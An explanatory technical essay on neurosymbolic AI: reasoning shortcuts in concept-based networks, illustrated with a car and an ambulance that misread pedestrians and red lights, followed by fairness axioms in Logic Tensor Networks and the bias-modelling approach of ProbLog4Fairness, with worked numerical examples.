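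*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) precisely defined a reasoning shortcut. A network has learned one if its concepts fit the training labels as well as possible but do not match the true concepts. More training of the same kind cannot remove it, because the loss is already at its minimum.

In their example, a car learns to confuse pedestrians with red lights, and the developers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The table shows what happens if the network has swapped the two concepts completely.

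| True scene | Network's concepts | Car's action | Ambulance's action | Correct action for ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | **go** | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car acts correctly in all four scenes, so no test of its actions can reveal the swap. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian but still obeys its rules, because the network detects only a red light.

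### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by treating a network as a map from true to predicted concepts. A map fits the training data if the rules derive the correct label from the predicted concepts in every training scene. One such map is the correct one and the rest are shortcuts. If the training data contain every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map, the number of maps that fit is

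∏ nᵧ^nᵧ,

where the product runs over all labels y, and nᵧ is the number of concept combinations that lead to label y.

In the example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and another predicts "red light only" in every scene where the car must stop. The formula assumes that the image fully determines the concepts and the concepts determine the action.

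Whether shortcuts exist depends on four things:

- **The rules.** A shortcut needs a label that follows from more than one combination of concepts.
- **The data.** If no training scene showed a pedestrian without a red light, the count would rise from 27 to 36. The nine additional maps all miss the lone pedestrian, so the car would drive on.
- **The training objective.** A loss that depends only on the action does not penalise wrong concepts.
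- **The architecture.** A network that predicts all concepts together from the whole image can mix them up more easily than one that predicts each concept separately.

For the actions "move forward" and "stop" in BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps, or about 10⁶⁹¹. Their experiments suggest that training often finds a shortcut, though the count does not measure how likely this is.

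Models can learn shortcuts even when the training data contain every combination of concepts. This happened on two tasks with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method based on fuzzy logic. In the first task, deciding whether the number of ones among three binary digits is odd, every run that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a shortcut, whichever method was used. In the second, adding two handwritten digits, between 82.9% and 100% of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned one, depending on the method.

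### Concepts and actions on real streets

BDD-OIA contains about 16,000 training frames from real driving scenes. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 concepts that explain them, such as an obstacle or a solid line on the left. Under the rules, for example, a car that stops does not move forward, and a clear road has no obstacle. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the predictions obey the rules.

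Actions and concepts have separate F1 scores. The entropy penalty in the table pushes the network to use all values of a concept about equally often. CBM-AUC is a comparison network that learns from concept labels but has no logic layer.

| Method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
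| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted actions slightly better than CBM-AUC but concepts far worse. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts regardless of what was in the scene. Someone who read these concepts as the car's reasons for stopping would often get a wrong explanation.

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. Many concepts were still wrong, partly because the labels were incomplete. In many frames where a left turn was possible, the annotators had not marked the concepts that permit it.

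### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy removes some of the maps that fit the data. The counts below come from applying the formulas of Marconato and colleagues to the example of the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights.

| Remedy | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 9 |
| Reconstruction | 6 |
| Training on the ambulance's task as well | 4 |
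| Each concept predicted separately | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, because labels for every combination rule out all maps except the correct one. But labelling all 21 concepts in 16,000 frames takes 336,000 yes-or-no judgements, and annotators make mistakes, as they did with the left turns in BDD-OIA.

Training on several tasks works when the tasks treat the concepts differently. The ambulance must go at a red light and stop for a pedestrian, which rules out swapping the two concepts. The three remaining shortcuts confuse only "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", and both vehicles stop in either case. In an experiment with a few pairs of digits, networks trained only on addition had a concept score of about 0, while networks trained on addition and multiplication scored between 98.3 and 99.8. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and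 has its own labels.

Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the image from its concepts and some information about style. It can't do this if it gives two different scenes the same concepts, so this rules out the shortcut that predicts "red light only" at every stop. The swap is still possible, because swapped concepts contain just as much information as correct ones. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

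Predicting each concept separately removes every shortcut in this example and did so in the two experiments with complete data. This is easy with digits because each digit has its own image, so the same network can read them one by one. But a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same picture, so the designer must find another way to separate them.

Separate prediction is not enough when the data are incomplete. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on sums of two even digits or two odd digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. A network can get all of these sums right while misreading every digit. For example, it can read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. It then reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which also equals 12.

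The networks in the next table all read each digit separately. The numbers are F1 scores for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

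With semantic loss and no remedy, the network scored 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. Reconstruction did not help, which makes sense because the misreading above still gives each digit its own value. Labels for 4 and 9 should be enough in theory, since the sums then determine all the other digits, but they had little effect on two of the three methods. So training may not find the right solution even when a shortcut has been ruled out in theory. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*.

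Combining labels with the entropy penalty worked much better, but the penalty is less suited to driving data than to digits. It favours predicting each value equally often, which fits the many datasets where the ten digits are about equally common. Pedestrians are absent from most driving scenes, yet the penalty pushes the network towards predicting them in half of all scenes.

### Admitting that a concept is uncertain

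If the data cannot determine which reading is right, the network's probabilities could at least reflect the uncertainty. Suppose one network reads the concepts correctly and another has swapped them. In a scene with only a pedestrian, the average of their predictions gives "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. The car still stops with certainty, because both readings require it, but the ambulance's developers can see that the concepts are unreliable.

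Marconato and colleagues prove that such averages fit the labels as well as the individual networks do, so the uncertainty doesn't reduce accuracy on the training task. A single network with independent outputs can't represent this uncertainty, as van Krieken and colleagues showed for semantic loss. If it gave each concept a probability of 0.5, the car would drive on in a quarter of cases.

BEARS, a method Marconato and others presented in 2024, trains several networks that fit the same labels but differ as much as possible in their concepts, then averages them. Disagreement between the networks warns that the concepts may be wrong and shows which ones most need labels, but it does not reveal which reading is correct. The method takes more computation than training one network, and if all the networks swap the same concepts, their average will be confident and wrong.

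### Benchmarks and theory since then

Researchers can now test for this problem with rsbench, a standard collection of benchmarks. Buleshnyi and colleagues describe its tasks as artificial ones in which users can adjust how common shortcuts are. It also includes measures of robustness and lets researchers test a network on new questions about the same concepts, similar to the move from the car to the ambulance.

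*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its main example, a network must match four outputs to four digits using only facts about sums, and swapping the digits 1 and 2 leaves every fact true. The stopping rule has the same kind of symmetry, because "pedestrian or red light" means the same as "red light or pedestrian", but the ambulance's rule breaks it. An engineer could look for such swaps before training, when it is still easy to add a rule or a task. This would not find shortcuts that merge concepts instead of swapping them, and these make up 21 of the 27 maps that fit the stopping rule.

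No general solution has emerged. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an overview of the field, covers ways to diagnose shortcuts and many remedies, but also an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts.

### A guarantee that depends on perception

A hard constraint is still useful when perception is imperfect. If a network's output is guaranteed to satisfy the rule "if the light is red, do not go", the car can run a red light only when the network fails to recognise it. If the network misses one red light in 200, for example, the car runs at most one in 200. Without the constraint, the car could also run red lights that the network had recognised.

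Proofs about conventional control software depend on perception in the same way. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves that a driving controller requests only safe accelerations, but the proofs need assumptions about the rest of the car. For example, the guarantee does not hold on steep, slippery roads where the car might roll backwards. The paper turns such assumptions into requirements, such as how far the sensors must reach, or into limits on where the car may drive itself.

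For a neural network, the corresponding requirement is a maximum rate of missed red lights. Because of reasoning shortcuts, engineers cannot infer this rate from how often the car acts correctly. They have to check the concept on labelled scenes, which takes fewer labels than training but still many. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one red light in 1,000, they need to test it on about 3,000 labelled red lights without a miss. The result applies only to streets and weather like those in the test.

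## Fairness rules in Logic Tensor Networks

Fairness rules often start with "for all", as in "for all applicants, a different gender would not have changed the decision". Logic Tensor Networks, introduced in 2016, turn such statements into a training signal. In *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, Kestel and Kern (2025) found only four approaches that explicitly combine logic with neural networks to reduce bias. Three of them use Logic Tensor Networks, and the fourth models the source of the bias.

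### How "for all" becomes a number

In a Logic Tensor Network, a classifier's output serves as the truth value of a statement. If a bank's network gives an applicant 0.9, then "approve this applicant" is 0.9 true. "And", "or" and "implies" become arithmetic, as in other fuzzy logics. "For all" becomes a kind of average over the people in the data:

truth of "for all" = 1 − ( Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ / n )^(1/p),

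where uᵢ is the truth value of the rule for person i, n is the number of people, and the engineer chooses p. Suppose the rule has a truth value of 0.9 for three people and 0.1 for a fourth. With p = 1, the result is the plain average, 0.7. With p = 2, it is about 0.54, and as p grows it approaches 0.1, the value for the worst-treated person.

A large p makes training follow a few outliers, although it seems fairer. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, got their best results with p = 1, but that setting lets a network make up for treating one person badly by doing slightly better on many others.

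The rules are called axioms, and the training labels are also expressed as axioms: "for all people who repaid, approve" and "for all people who did not repay, do not approve". The program combines the truth values of all axioms into one number, called the satisfaction, and training minimises 1 minus that number. A fairness axiom is therefore a soft constraint with an adjustable weight.

### Definitions that conflict

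Three common definitions of fairness compare groups:

- **Demographic parity:** the bank approves the same share of each group.
- **Equalised odds:** among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would not. These shares are the true positive rate and the false positive rate.
- **Predictive parity:** among approved applicants, the same share of each group would repay, and the same holds among refused applicants.

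Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The groups' base rates are then 50% and 20%. A perfect predictor approves those 70 people, which breaks demographic parity. To restore parity, the bank could approve 35 people in each group, choosing those who would repay wherever possible.

| | Approved, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
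|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 and 20 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| 35 from each group | 35 and 35 | 70% and 100% | 0% and 19% |

The bank now refuses 15 people in group A who would repay and lends to 15 in group B who would not. As long as it makes the same number of loans to each group, it will make at least 30 errors. Changing that number between 20 and 50 only changes who bears them. With 20 loans per group, the bank refuses 30 people in group A who would repay, and with 50, it lends to 30 people in group B who would not.

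Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict in general. Let b be a group's base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The bank approves a share t × b + f × (1 − b) of the group. Under equalised odds, t and f are the same for both groups, so their approval rates differ by (t − f) × (difference in base rates). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. Both definitions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or t = f. If t = f, the bank approves reliable and unreliable people equally often, for example by approving everyone.

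Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together only if the base rates are equal. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused members, weighted by the share of the group in each set. If these repayment rates and shares are the same in both groups, the base rates must be too.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that equalised odds and predictive parity also conflict. When base rates differ, both can hold only if the predictor is perfect or always wrong. For example, a bank might approve 40% of the reliable people in each group and nobody else. Its error rates are equal across groups, and everyone it approves repays. But 37.5% of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, compared with 13% in group B.

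These results apply to every predictor, but they concern exact equality, so small gaps on several measures can coexist when base rates are close. Training a Logic Tensor Network on conflicting axioms produces no warning, only a compromise with a lower truth value. Very heavy weights on both demographic parity and equalised odds would push the network towards t = f, where its decisions carry no information about repayment.

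### Query, add an axiom, retrain

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, used Logic Tensor Networks in a cycle:

1. Train a network on the data.
2. Look for unequal treatment, by computing the truth value of a logical query or with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.
3. Write an axiom against the problem.
4. Continue training from the saved weights with the axiom added, and repeat until the user is satisfied.

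In their fairness experiments, the query step pointed to possible unequal treatment by gender. Under the new axiom, if the model predicts that a woman in a given risk class will default, it should predict the same for a man in that class, and vice versa (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*). With a plain average, the predicted default rates of the two groups should therefore match within each class.

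The axiom allows different treatment of people with different risks, unlike demographic parity across all applicants. But the classes are based on the model's own risk estimates. If the model wrongly puts reliable women into a high-risk class, a comparison within that class will not reveal the error.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tested the method on three standard datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, German Credit is used to predict credit risk, and COMPAS is used to predict whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They report that their networks met the fairness measures while matching the best existing classifiers. *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022) reports better accuracy than another constraint-based network, with fairness maintained on two common measures. This comparison cannot show how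 much of the benefit came from querying the network and how much came from the axiom, which an engineer could have included from the start.

Adding an axiom can strongly change a network. In an image example from 2024, a network classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. It was then retrained with the axiom that striped, horse-like animals that are not black and white are not zebras. Five iterations raised the axiom's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94, and the truth value of "zebra" for the quagga fell to 0.08.

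### Demographic parity as a single axiom

Greco and colleagues wrote demographic parity as the formula "everyone in the privileged group gets a positive prediction if and only if everyone in the other group does". In ordinary logic, this is a very weak test of parity. If a bank refuses at least one man and at least one woman, both halves are false, so the formula is true, even if the bank approves 99% of men and 1% of women.

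The formula expresses parity only because it is evaluated with fuzzy arithmetic. With p = 1, "everyone in the group gets a positive prediction" becomes the group's average output, and "if and only if" requires the two groups' averages to match. Each average must cover only the group's own members. If it covered the whole dataset and counted the statement as fully true for non-members, the axiom would compare the number of negative predictions in each group instead of the rate.

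The definition of "implies" also matters. Greco and colleagues chose the Gödel version, in which "if u then v" has the value 1 when u is at most v, and the value v otherwise. Training can then satisfy "if privileged, then positive" only by raising the prediction, which is appropriate because a person's group is fixed. Other versions also reduced the gap on the Adult dataset, but accuracy dropped noticeably where parity was best.

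The protected attribute was gender for Adult and German Credit, and race for COMPAS. All results are averages over five splits of the data. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Dataset | Accuracy without → with the axiom | Parity gap "baseline" → with the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% → 82.3% | 0.200 → 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% → 64.3% | 0.095 → 0.020 |
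| German Credit | 67.5% → 69.9% | 0.067 → 0.021 |

The gaps became small and accuracy rose, which Greco and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. However, the baseline gaps match those in the recorded data to three decimal places on all three datasets. A network that misclassifies a fifth to a third of the people is unlikely to match them this closely. The table therefore probably compares the new network's gaps with those in the data, and does not show how large the gaps were in the predictions of the network without the axiom.

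Parity did not reduce the network's accuracy. On Adult, the gap of 0.2 in the data means that parity would lower a perfect predictor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The network already misclassified about 18% of people, so it could reach parity by making different errors. Greco and colleagues likewise suggest that the axiom mostly changed predictions for people near the cut-off whom the network had misclassified. A more accurate network would have fewer errors to change in this way.

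The German Credit result is weak for other reasons. The dataset has 1,000 people, 700 of them good credit risks, so predicting "good" for everyone would be 70% accurate and have no parity gap. Chance can also shift the gap by about 0.06 in a sample of this size, so a measured gap of 0.021 does not show that the gap among new applicants would be close to zero.

Greco and colleagues compared their method's accuracy with figures from other papers, without rerunning the other methods. On the Adult dataset, a network with fairness constraints built into its loss was more accurate than theirs, and the remaining methods were less accurate. The axiom's main advantage is that an engineer can replace it without rewriting the loss.

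### Would the decision change for someone of another gender?

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would get the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Changing only the gender or race entry in an application is not enough to test this, because gender or race may have affected other entries. The definition therefore needs a causal model, which describes what influences what.

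Suppose that income, in thousands, is 30 + 10m + u, where m is 1 for men and 0 for women, and u stands for everything else. A woman who earns 35 has u = 5, so as a man she would earn 45. A bank that approves everyone earning at least 40, without asking about gender, refuses her but would approve her as a man, so the decision is counterfactually unfair. If the causal model has no link from gender to income, she would also earn 35 as a man, and the same decision is fair. Whether the decision is fair therefore depends on the causal model, and we cannot tell from income data alone which model is right.

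Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, made this definition an axiom: for every person and every counterpart, "approve the person if and only if you approve the counterpart". They generated the counterparts beforehand with causal normalising flows. This technique needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and learns the size of the effects from data. In the graph for law school applicants, for example, gender and race influence test scores and grades. The researchers took partial graphs from earlier papers, so any mistakes in those graphs carry over to their results.

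Fuzzy arithmetic slightly distorts this axiom too. They use 1 − u + uv for "if u then v". If we compute "if and only if" as the product of the two implications, outputs of 1 and 0.9 for a person and their counterpart give a truth value of 0.9, but two outputs of 0.5 give only 0.56. Training thus rewards certainty as well as equal treatment, which is a poor incentive for borderline cases. For networks that predict scores, Heilmann and colleagues use a measure of closeness that avoids this problem.

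They first trained each network for accuracy and then added the fairness axiom. In the table, the counterfactual gap is the average squared difference between the outputs for a person and their counterpart. If every output were 0 or 1, the gap would equal the share of people whose decision changes. "Subgroups" means a separate axiom for each subgroup, such as each combination of gender and race in Adult.

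| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy axioms only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 67.1% | 0.156 |
| With fairness axiom | 75.8% | 0.065 | 67.5% | 0.047 |
| With axioms for subgroups | 81.2% | 0.055 | 65.1% | 0.045 |
| Counterparts as extra training data | 82.5% | 0.074 | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| GAN-based method | 77.7% | 0.216 | 68.5% | 0.107 |
| DCEVAE | 83.1% | 0.109 | 66.5% | 0.188 |

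The axioms reduced the gap by more than half. But about 76% of the people in Adult earn at most $50,000, so a network that predicted this for everyone would match the accuracy of the second row and have no gap. The version with subgroup axioms is more convincing because it is clearly more accurate than such a network.

The most informative comparison is with the network that had the same counterparts as extra training data but no axiom. On Adult, the subgroup axioms gave a smaller gap than this network did, but accuracy was 1.3 points lower. The last two methods use generative models to create their own counterparts, so testing them on counterparts they didn't create puts them at a disadvantage, as Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge.

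An average can also hide differences between subgroups. When a single axiom covered everyone in the Adult dataset, the gap shrank most for white men, the largest subgroup, and grew for women in the "other" ethnic category. Separate axioms for each subgroup mostly prevented this. But the average gap in the worst subgroup was higher with separate axioms (0.084) than with a single one (0.066), though it varied a lot between runs.

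Earlier research found no counterfactual unfairness by gender in the law school data. A network trained only for accuracy still had a gap of 0.096, which must come from the network or from errors in the generated counterparts. The axioms reduced the gap to 0.003 or less.

Heilmann and colleagues also searched for features that nobody can change but that, if different, would have reversed an unfavourable prediction. In COMPAS, age was such a feature more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They added an axiom stating that changing the age of these Black defendants should not change the prediction. With the subgroup axioms in place, this lowered the counterfactual gap from 0.045 to 0.025 and accuracy from 65.1% to 63.3%. But the difference between the groups grew for other features, especially the number of prior offences. On Adult, they added three such axioms one after another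 in a single run, and the gap in the worst subgroup fell from 0.073 to 0.070, then rose to 0.100 and 0.139.

### The same rule without logic

Kestel and Kern tested whether the logical form itself makes a difference. They used data from the American Community Survey to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. In the data, 72.9% of white and Asian people had it, compared with 61.3% of everyone else. They trained a network for accuracy, then continued training one version with a counterfactual axiom and another with an ordinary cross-entropy penalty that had the same aim.

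| Version | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| With axiom | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| With ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

Both versions reduced the gaps by similar amounts without reducing accuracy. Kestel and Kern see no notable difference between them and argue for logic because it is more convenient. An engineer can add a rule such as "everyone in group 2 gets a positive outcome" without working out a new penalty.

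They created each counterpart by changing only the real person's race, without using a causal model. This discourages the network from using race directly but still lets it use features that correlate with race, which probably explains much of the remaining parity gap. They measured group fairness but not how often changing a person's race changed the prediction, so the test does not show how well either network learned the rule.

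### A high truth value is not a guarantee

Kestel and Kern state that Logic Tensor Networks cannot guarantee that their constraints are satisfied, because training only raises the degree to which the constraints hold. All the gaps in the experiments above are greater than zero. Heilmann and colleagues write in the abstract of their paper's conference version that neurosymbolic models allow logical constraints that are "often guaranteed to be satisfied", which is true of constraint layers but not of the networks they trained.

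Even a truth value of 1 would show only that a fairness rule holds for the people included in the calculation. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez point out that "for all" in a Logic Tensor Network ranges over the available examples, while in logic it can range over infinitely many. The axioms are not used after training, so an ordinary neural network decides on each new applicant, and nothing checks or corrects its decision.

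A bank that uses such a network therefore has to measure fairness on new people, as it would with any other network. With 1,000 decisions in each group, a measured parity gap has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The result holds only if future applicants resemble those in the sample.

For cases that need a guarantee, Kestel and Kern suggest Logical Neural Networks, which build the formulas into the network's structure. They know of nobody who has used these networks to reduce bias. Such a design could at best guarantee rules about individuals or pairs, not equal rates across groups.

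### Checking pairs of people with a solver

In the best-known version of individual fairness, from 2012, the difference between two people's outcomes must be at most k times the difference between the people, for some fixed number k. Someone has to decide how to measure both differences. Kestel and Kern print the inequality backwards, so that the difference between the people must be at most k times the difference between their outcomes. That rule would forbid giving the same outcome to any two people who differ at all, and a Logic Tensor Network would train towards it without raising an error.

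A solver can use two copies of a network to check a rule for every possible pair of inputs, as in *CertiFair*. Suppose a network computes the score max(0, i − 4 − 2g), where i is income on a scale from 0 to 10 and g is 1 for women and 0 for men. The bank approves scores of at least 1, so men need an income of 5 and women need 7. The solver gives the two copies the same income but opposite genders, and looks for an income at which the decisions differ, such as 6.

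The solver considers whether each copy's score is zero or positive, which gives four cases. Within each case, the network is a linear formula. If no case had a solution, the network would be fair for every income from 0 to 10, including incomes not in the data. But the number of cases can double with every additional unit of this kind, so a complete check of a large network may never finish.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) applies a more gradual method to trained networks. Concolic testing runs a program on an actual input and records the conditions that determined its path, such as "the score is positive". A solver then finds an input that takes a different path, and the process repeats. Each unfair pair it finds is real, but if it finds none, that proves fairness only once the search has covered all paths.

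A solver can also repair a network by searching for new weights. In the example, changing the 2 in front of g to 0 is enough. The repair's guarantees depend on the constraints the solver had to satisfy.

| Method | What it establishes | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Network | a high average truth value | people in the training data |
| Unfinished solver search | no unfair pair found so far | paths already explored |
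| Complete solver search | no unfair pair exists | all inputs within the stated limits |
| Repair of listed pairs | these pairs get equal treatment | the listed pairs only |
| Repair over a whole range | no unfair pair remains | all inputs within that range |

The stronger guarantees apply only to a narrow rule. The bank that approves everyone earning at least 40 passes the solver's check for every possible applicant because it never uses gender. But it still refuses the woman who earns 35 and would have earned 45 as a man, according to the causal model. A solver could check her case only if someone first wrote that causal model into the rule.

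## ProbLog4Fairness: describing the bias instead of the fair outcome

Logic Tensor Networks start from a rule about what fair decisions look like. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how the training data became biased, for example because loan officers wrongly refused some applicants from a poor district. It then trains a network through this description, so that the network learns what the labels would have been without the bias. A bank that uses this method has to state how biased its records are instead of choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds.

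### From fair labels to biased ones

ProbLog is a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. Two lines are enough to describe biased lending:

```
0.21 :: wrongly_refused(X) :- poor_district(X).
approved(X) :- can_repay(X), not wrongly_refused(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". In these lines, the bank approves people who can repay, except that it wrongly refuses 21% of those from the poor district. ProbLog computes the probability of an approval by weighted model counting.

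DeepProbLog, the extension of ProbLog that Marconato and colleagues used on driving data, lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities that the programmer must supply in ProbLog. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, used it to train a network to recognize digits from their sums alone. ProbLog4Fairness also learns from indirect labels. Its network estimates whether each applicant can repay, but the training data contain only the bank's decisions.

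Suppose the network estimates that an applicant from the district has a 0.8 chance of repaying. The program then predicts an approval with probability 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632, and training compares this with the bank's decision. An approval pushes the network's estimate up as strongly as in ordinary training, but a refusal pushes it down less than half as strongly as it ordinarily would (the slope of the loss is 2.15 instead of 5), because the refusal may have been biased. If the bank approved 63.2% of similar applicants from the district, the loss is lowest when the network's estimate is 0.8.

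### Label, measurement and historical bias

Adriaensen and colleagues provide program templates for three kinds of bias.

| Bias | Example | When the program is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias: the recorded decision is wrong | a loan officer refuses people of one ethnicity who could repay | in training only |
| Measurement bias: a recorded feature is wrong | "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave | in training, and afterwards if the features are still wrong |
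| Historical bias: discrimination changed the feature itself | people shut out of good jobs have lower incomes and default more often | after training, under the assumption described below |

The template for label bias has four probabilities, one for wrongful refusals and one for wrongful approvals in each group. Engineers can delete the lines for errors they think never happen. After training, they can remove the program and use the network alone, because the network has learned to predict the unbiased label from correct features.

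For measurement bias, the program averages the network's predictions over the possible true values of the feature, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a woman's record lists an unstable job, but 30% of women with such records actually have stable ones. If the network gives her a 0.9 chance of repaying with a stable job and 0.5 with an unstable one, the program predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If new applicants' records have the same fault, the program must still be used after training.

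With historical bias, the low income and the defaults are real. Adriaensen and colleagues sometimes assume that income would affect repayment the same way in a world without discrimination. The bank can then train an ordinary network on its data and add the program afterwards to predict how each applicant would have done in that world. The researchers see this as a way to give more opportunities to people who suffered discrimination. But applicants still have to repay the loan from their actual income, so a higher score can lead to a loan they can't afford.

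### Why the data cannot reveal the bias

It would be convenient if training could find the 21% by itself. But other combinations fit the bank's records equally well.

| Chance of repaying | Wrongful refusals | Predicted approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | 0% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 21% | 63.2% |
| 100% | 36.8% | 63.2% |

More records of the same kind would only confirm the 63.2% and could not determine the bias rate, which statisticians therefore call unidentifiable. If training adjusted the bias rate together with the network, it could end at any of these rows, including the one with no bias, so Adriaensen and colleagues exclude this option.

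In *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues study the same problem in data where only some of the positive cases have a label. For example, people without health insurance are less likely to get a diagnosis for a disease they have. They show that infinitely many explanations fit such data, and that extra assumptions can single out one of them. One such assumption is that the features fully determine the answer. This makes sense when the question is whether an object is in a picture, but for the bank it would select the last row of the table, in which everyone with these features repays. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that the solution is also unique if the true answer and the chance of a label both follow logistic curves with different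 parameters. A bank has little reason to believe that its officers' prejudice follows such a curve.

The rate therefore has to come from outside, either from earlier research or from a sample with both biased and correct labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 people from the disadvantaged group who deserve a positive label are enough to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 21%, the estimate could then fall between 11% and 31%, which would put the applicant's chance of repaying anywhere from 0.71 to 0.92. The formula is cautious, so the error would usually be smaller. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them anyway.

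### Circuits with a hidden fair label

An earlier method does learn the bias rates from the data, by assuming that the fair labels satisfy demographic parity. In *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020) learn a circuit from the data that represents how likely each combination of features and labels is. The circuit includes a hidden fair label, which is independent of the person's group. The recorded label depends only on the fair label and the group. Without this second restriction, the hidden label could be unrelated to everything in the data and the circuit would fit just as well.

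Even so, the model fits the data equally well if "deserves a loan" and "does not deserve a loan" are swapped, which would reverse every decision. Choi and colleagues deal with this by starting training from the assumption that every recorded label is fair. Training then moves away from that assumption where it doesn't fit the data.

ProbLog4Fairness tested the method on artificial data in which the fair labels were known. Among people who deserved a positive label, 80% of the minority and 90% of the majority got one. Among people who did not, 10% of the minority and 40% of the majority still got one. The circuit's accuracy in predicting the fair labels was about 17 percentage points higher than that of a classifier with a fairness constraint. However, the fair labels satisfied demographic parity by design. If the groups really differ, the circuit will treat the difference as bias.

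Choi and colleagues also show that a proof of fairness is only as reliable as the model it uses. In their example, a classifier gives one group an average score of 0.65 and the other 0.52. A model that wrongly assumes a certain feature is equally common in both groups puts both averages at 0.55, so the classifier looks fair.

### Tests on simulated people

Adriaensen and colleagues generated datasets of 10,000 people, each with an income, three related features such as education, and a correct label that also depended on chance. They then introduced one kind of bias against one group, at rates from 0% to 100%, and gave the program the true rate. They compared ProbLog4Fairness with five other approaches:

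- a network trained on the correct data, as an upper limit
- a network trained on the biased data, with no correction
- a network that does not receive the person's group as an input
- massaging, which changes some labels in both groups before training to even out the approval rates
- a correction after training that enforces demographic parity.

For all three kinds of bias, ProbLog4Fairness came close to the upper limit on both accuracy and disparity, the difference between the groups' average predictions. The upper limit was only about 70% accuracy because chance had a large effect on the labels. The fairness methods generally removed the disparity but predicted the correct labels less accurately.

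When the correct labels themselves favoured one group, ProbLog4Fairness kept this real difference and removed only the disparity due to bias, while the other fairness methods forced the whole disparity to zero.

These conditions are favourable because the program contained the same mechanism and rate that had produced the bias. In the test of measurement bias, the networks also received correct features for the people they had to classify, which a bank with faulty records will rarely have.

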